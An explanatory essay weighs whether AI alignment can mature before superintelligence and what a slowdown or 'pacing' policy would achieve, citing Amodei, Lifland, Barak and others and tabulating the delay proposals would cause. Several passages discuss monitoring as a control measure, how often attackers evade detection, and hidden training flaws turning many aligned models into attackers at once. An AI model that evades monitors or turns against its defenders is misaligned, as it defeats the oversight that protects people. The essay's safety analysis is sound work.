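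Measuring a rare failure rate also takes many trials. If a system has run n times without failing, statisticians can be 95 percent confident that its failure rate is below about 3/n. Showing that the rate is below 1 in 10,000 therefore takes about 30,000 trials without a failure. Airlines make that many flights in less than a day, but nobody will launch 30,000 superintelligences to measure how often they fail. If a mature safety field can predict its failure rates, developers will have to base their predictions on something else, such as a theory or evidence from weaker models.

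The opposing view is that AI will improve gradually, so developers will keep getting chances to correct mistakes. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* reports that Adrià Garriga-Alonso left his job in AI safety because he thought current methods would be enough. He argues that people can fail at alignment many times and still recover. He thinks no new model will suddenly dominate the world, because training one takes enormous capital, models improve fairly slowly during training, and progress so far has been smooth. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton made a related case in their 2025 essay "AI as Normal Technology". They expect AI to change the economy over decades because organisations adopt new technology slowly. They favour policies that help society withstand failures and recover from them.

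Barak goes further and argues that humanity could survive an unaligned superintelligence, because the damage an agent can do depends on its power relative to everyone else's. North Korea's weapons might have let it rule the world two hundred years ago, but today it is a poor and isolated state. Barak accepts that a single superintelligence trying to destroy humanity would succeed. If there are many, though, he expects the aligned ones to contain the others, as long as more computing power goes into defence than attack.

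A weakness of this argument is that the defenders may share the same flaws. A few companies train most of the leading models with similar methods, so a hidden flaw in those methods could turn many defenders into attackers at once and shift the balance of computing power toward the attackers.

People on both sides agree that evidence is missing on how well alignment methods work on models far more capable than people. Jan Leike, who leads alignment science at Anthropic and believes safeguards can improve step by step along with the models, told Transformer that researchers are still working "on easy mode" because models aren't really superhuman yet. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, expects many methods to start breaking down once models are far beyond people. Optimists reply that a method of motivating a mind can work even if that mind understands it. Plenty of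 people know which hormones make them love their children and don't want to stop loving them. That is a reason to think simple methods might keep working, but people might not survive testing them on a superintelligence.

### What would a slowdown be for?

If alignment follows the operating-system pattern, waiting until the field is mature means waiting forever. A slowdown then needs some other aim.

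In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that developers could greatly reduce the risk if slowing down gained them "even an extra year or two" before models became critically capable, and they used the time to advance alignment. He had seen little point in a pause in 2023, when studying models for signs of deception would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria, but he thinks models are now capable enough to learn from. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* lists what he would use the time for, including more careful operations, longer testing and research into what happens inside models.

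A year or two is short by the standards of any safety field. In the table of AI speed-ups, only two of the eight cases finish within two years, and both assume that AI makes most of the work 100 times as fast. But Amodei promised a large reduction in risk, which is easier to achieve than maturity. Two years would have been enough to repair many known flaws in Multics or Firefox, though not to show that no serious ones remained. Studying today's models for longer also can't provide evidence about much stronger ones, so the extra time would help most if developers spread it over several small increases in capability and studied each new model before building the next.

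Lifland (2026) argues in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* that making the risk very small would take many years. He writes for the AI Futures Project, a research group headed by former OpenAI employee Daniel Kokotajlo. Lifland would pause AI research as soon as possible and use the time to seek an agreement with China, because America's lead is far too short for it to slow down alone for years. According to Semafor's *A new plan emerges for AI apocalypse avoidance*, the group's preferred agreement would pause the most advanced research for a couple of years and reads a bit like a fairy tale in which leaders set aside politics and greed.

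Lifland wants to prevent dangerous AI until people know with high confidence how to build it safely, which would require alignment to mature. If it never does, the restraint becomes permanent, and its supporters would have to defend it as permanent. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable, because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and people would lose its benefits. He believes the right choices can make the risks very small. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts this without really arguing for it.

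A less drastic policy would tie development to measured risk. A company would have to convince outside auditors that a model was safe before releasing it, and stop if it couldn't. Nobody would have to guess how many years alignment needs. Westover compares this policy to driving towards a cliff and planning to brake near the edge, when the brakes may be weaker than the driver thinks. He also expects commercial pressure to determine the outcome in doubtful cases, since nobody knows what a sound argument for safety would look like. The history of computer security gives him some support, because the field has never learned to measure a system's risk, and the Orange Book's evaluations were so slow that vendors and buyers went ahead without them.

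A third approach gives up on an end point and manages the speed of AI continuously. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, describes pacing as going faster when security and institutions can cope and slower when they can't. He thinks it would be a blunder to halt and then resume from a worse position, but he admits that nobody has worked out how pacing would operate. Several proposals now come with estimates of the delay they would cause:

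| Proposal | Estimated delay |
|---|---|
| Developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to build its successors | About 2 months until AI fully automates AI research, and 3.5 to 5 months until it can do nearly all office work |
| The same, with a wait of 14 days, which Anthropic has agreed to try | About 2 weeks and 4 weeks |
| A company postpones one large training run by six weeks but continues its other research | 2 or 3 days until dangerous capabilities arrive |
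| Companies may spend at most 15 percent of their computing power on making AI more capable, from January 2027 | About a year until AI research accelerates sharply |

The last estimate comes from *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026), and the others come from Lifland. All of them depend on models of how AI will speed up AI research, and nobody has been able to test those models. Only the limit on computing power gains as much time as Amodei asked for, and Larsen and Dean think a year would most likely not be enough. They want governments to use that year to negotiate a more lasting agreement.

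Barak would manage the risk by always devoting a large, fixed share of computing power to safety, much of it to monitoring. Monitoring helps because an attacker who fears detection has to escape notice with every request, even if he needs only one forbidden answer. If each request had an independent 5 percent chance of raising an alarm, only about 0.6 percent of attackers could make 100 requests unnoticed. Computer security has managed its risks in roughly this way for decades, with monitoring, patches and repairs after each break-in. The method depends on surviving the break-ins, so it offers little to anyone who believes we could not recover from the first serious failure of a superhuman AI.
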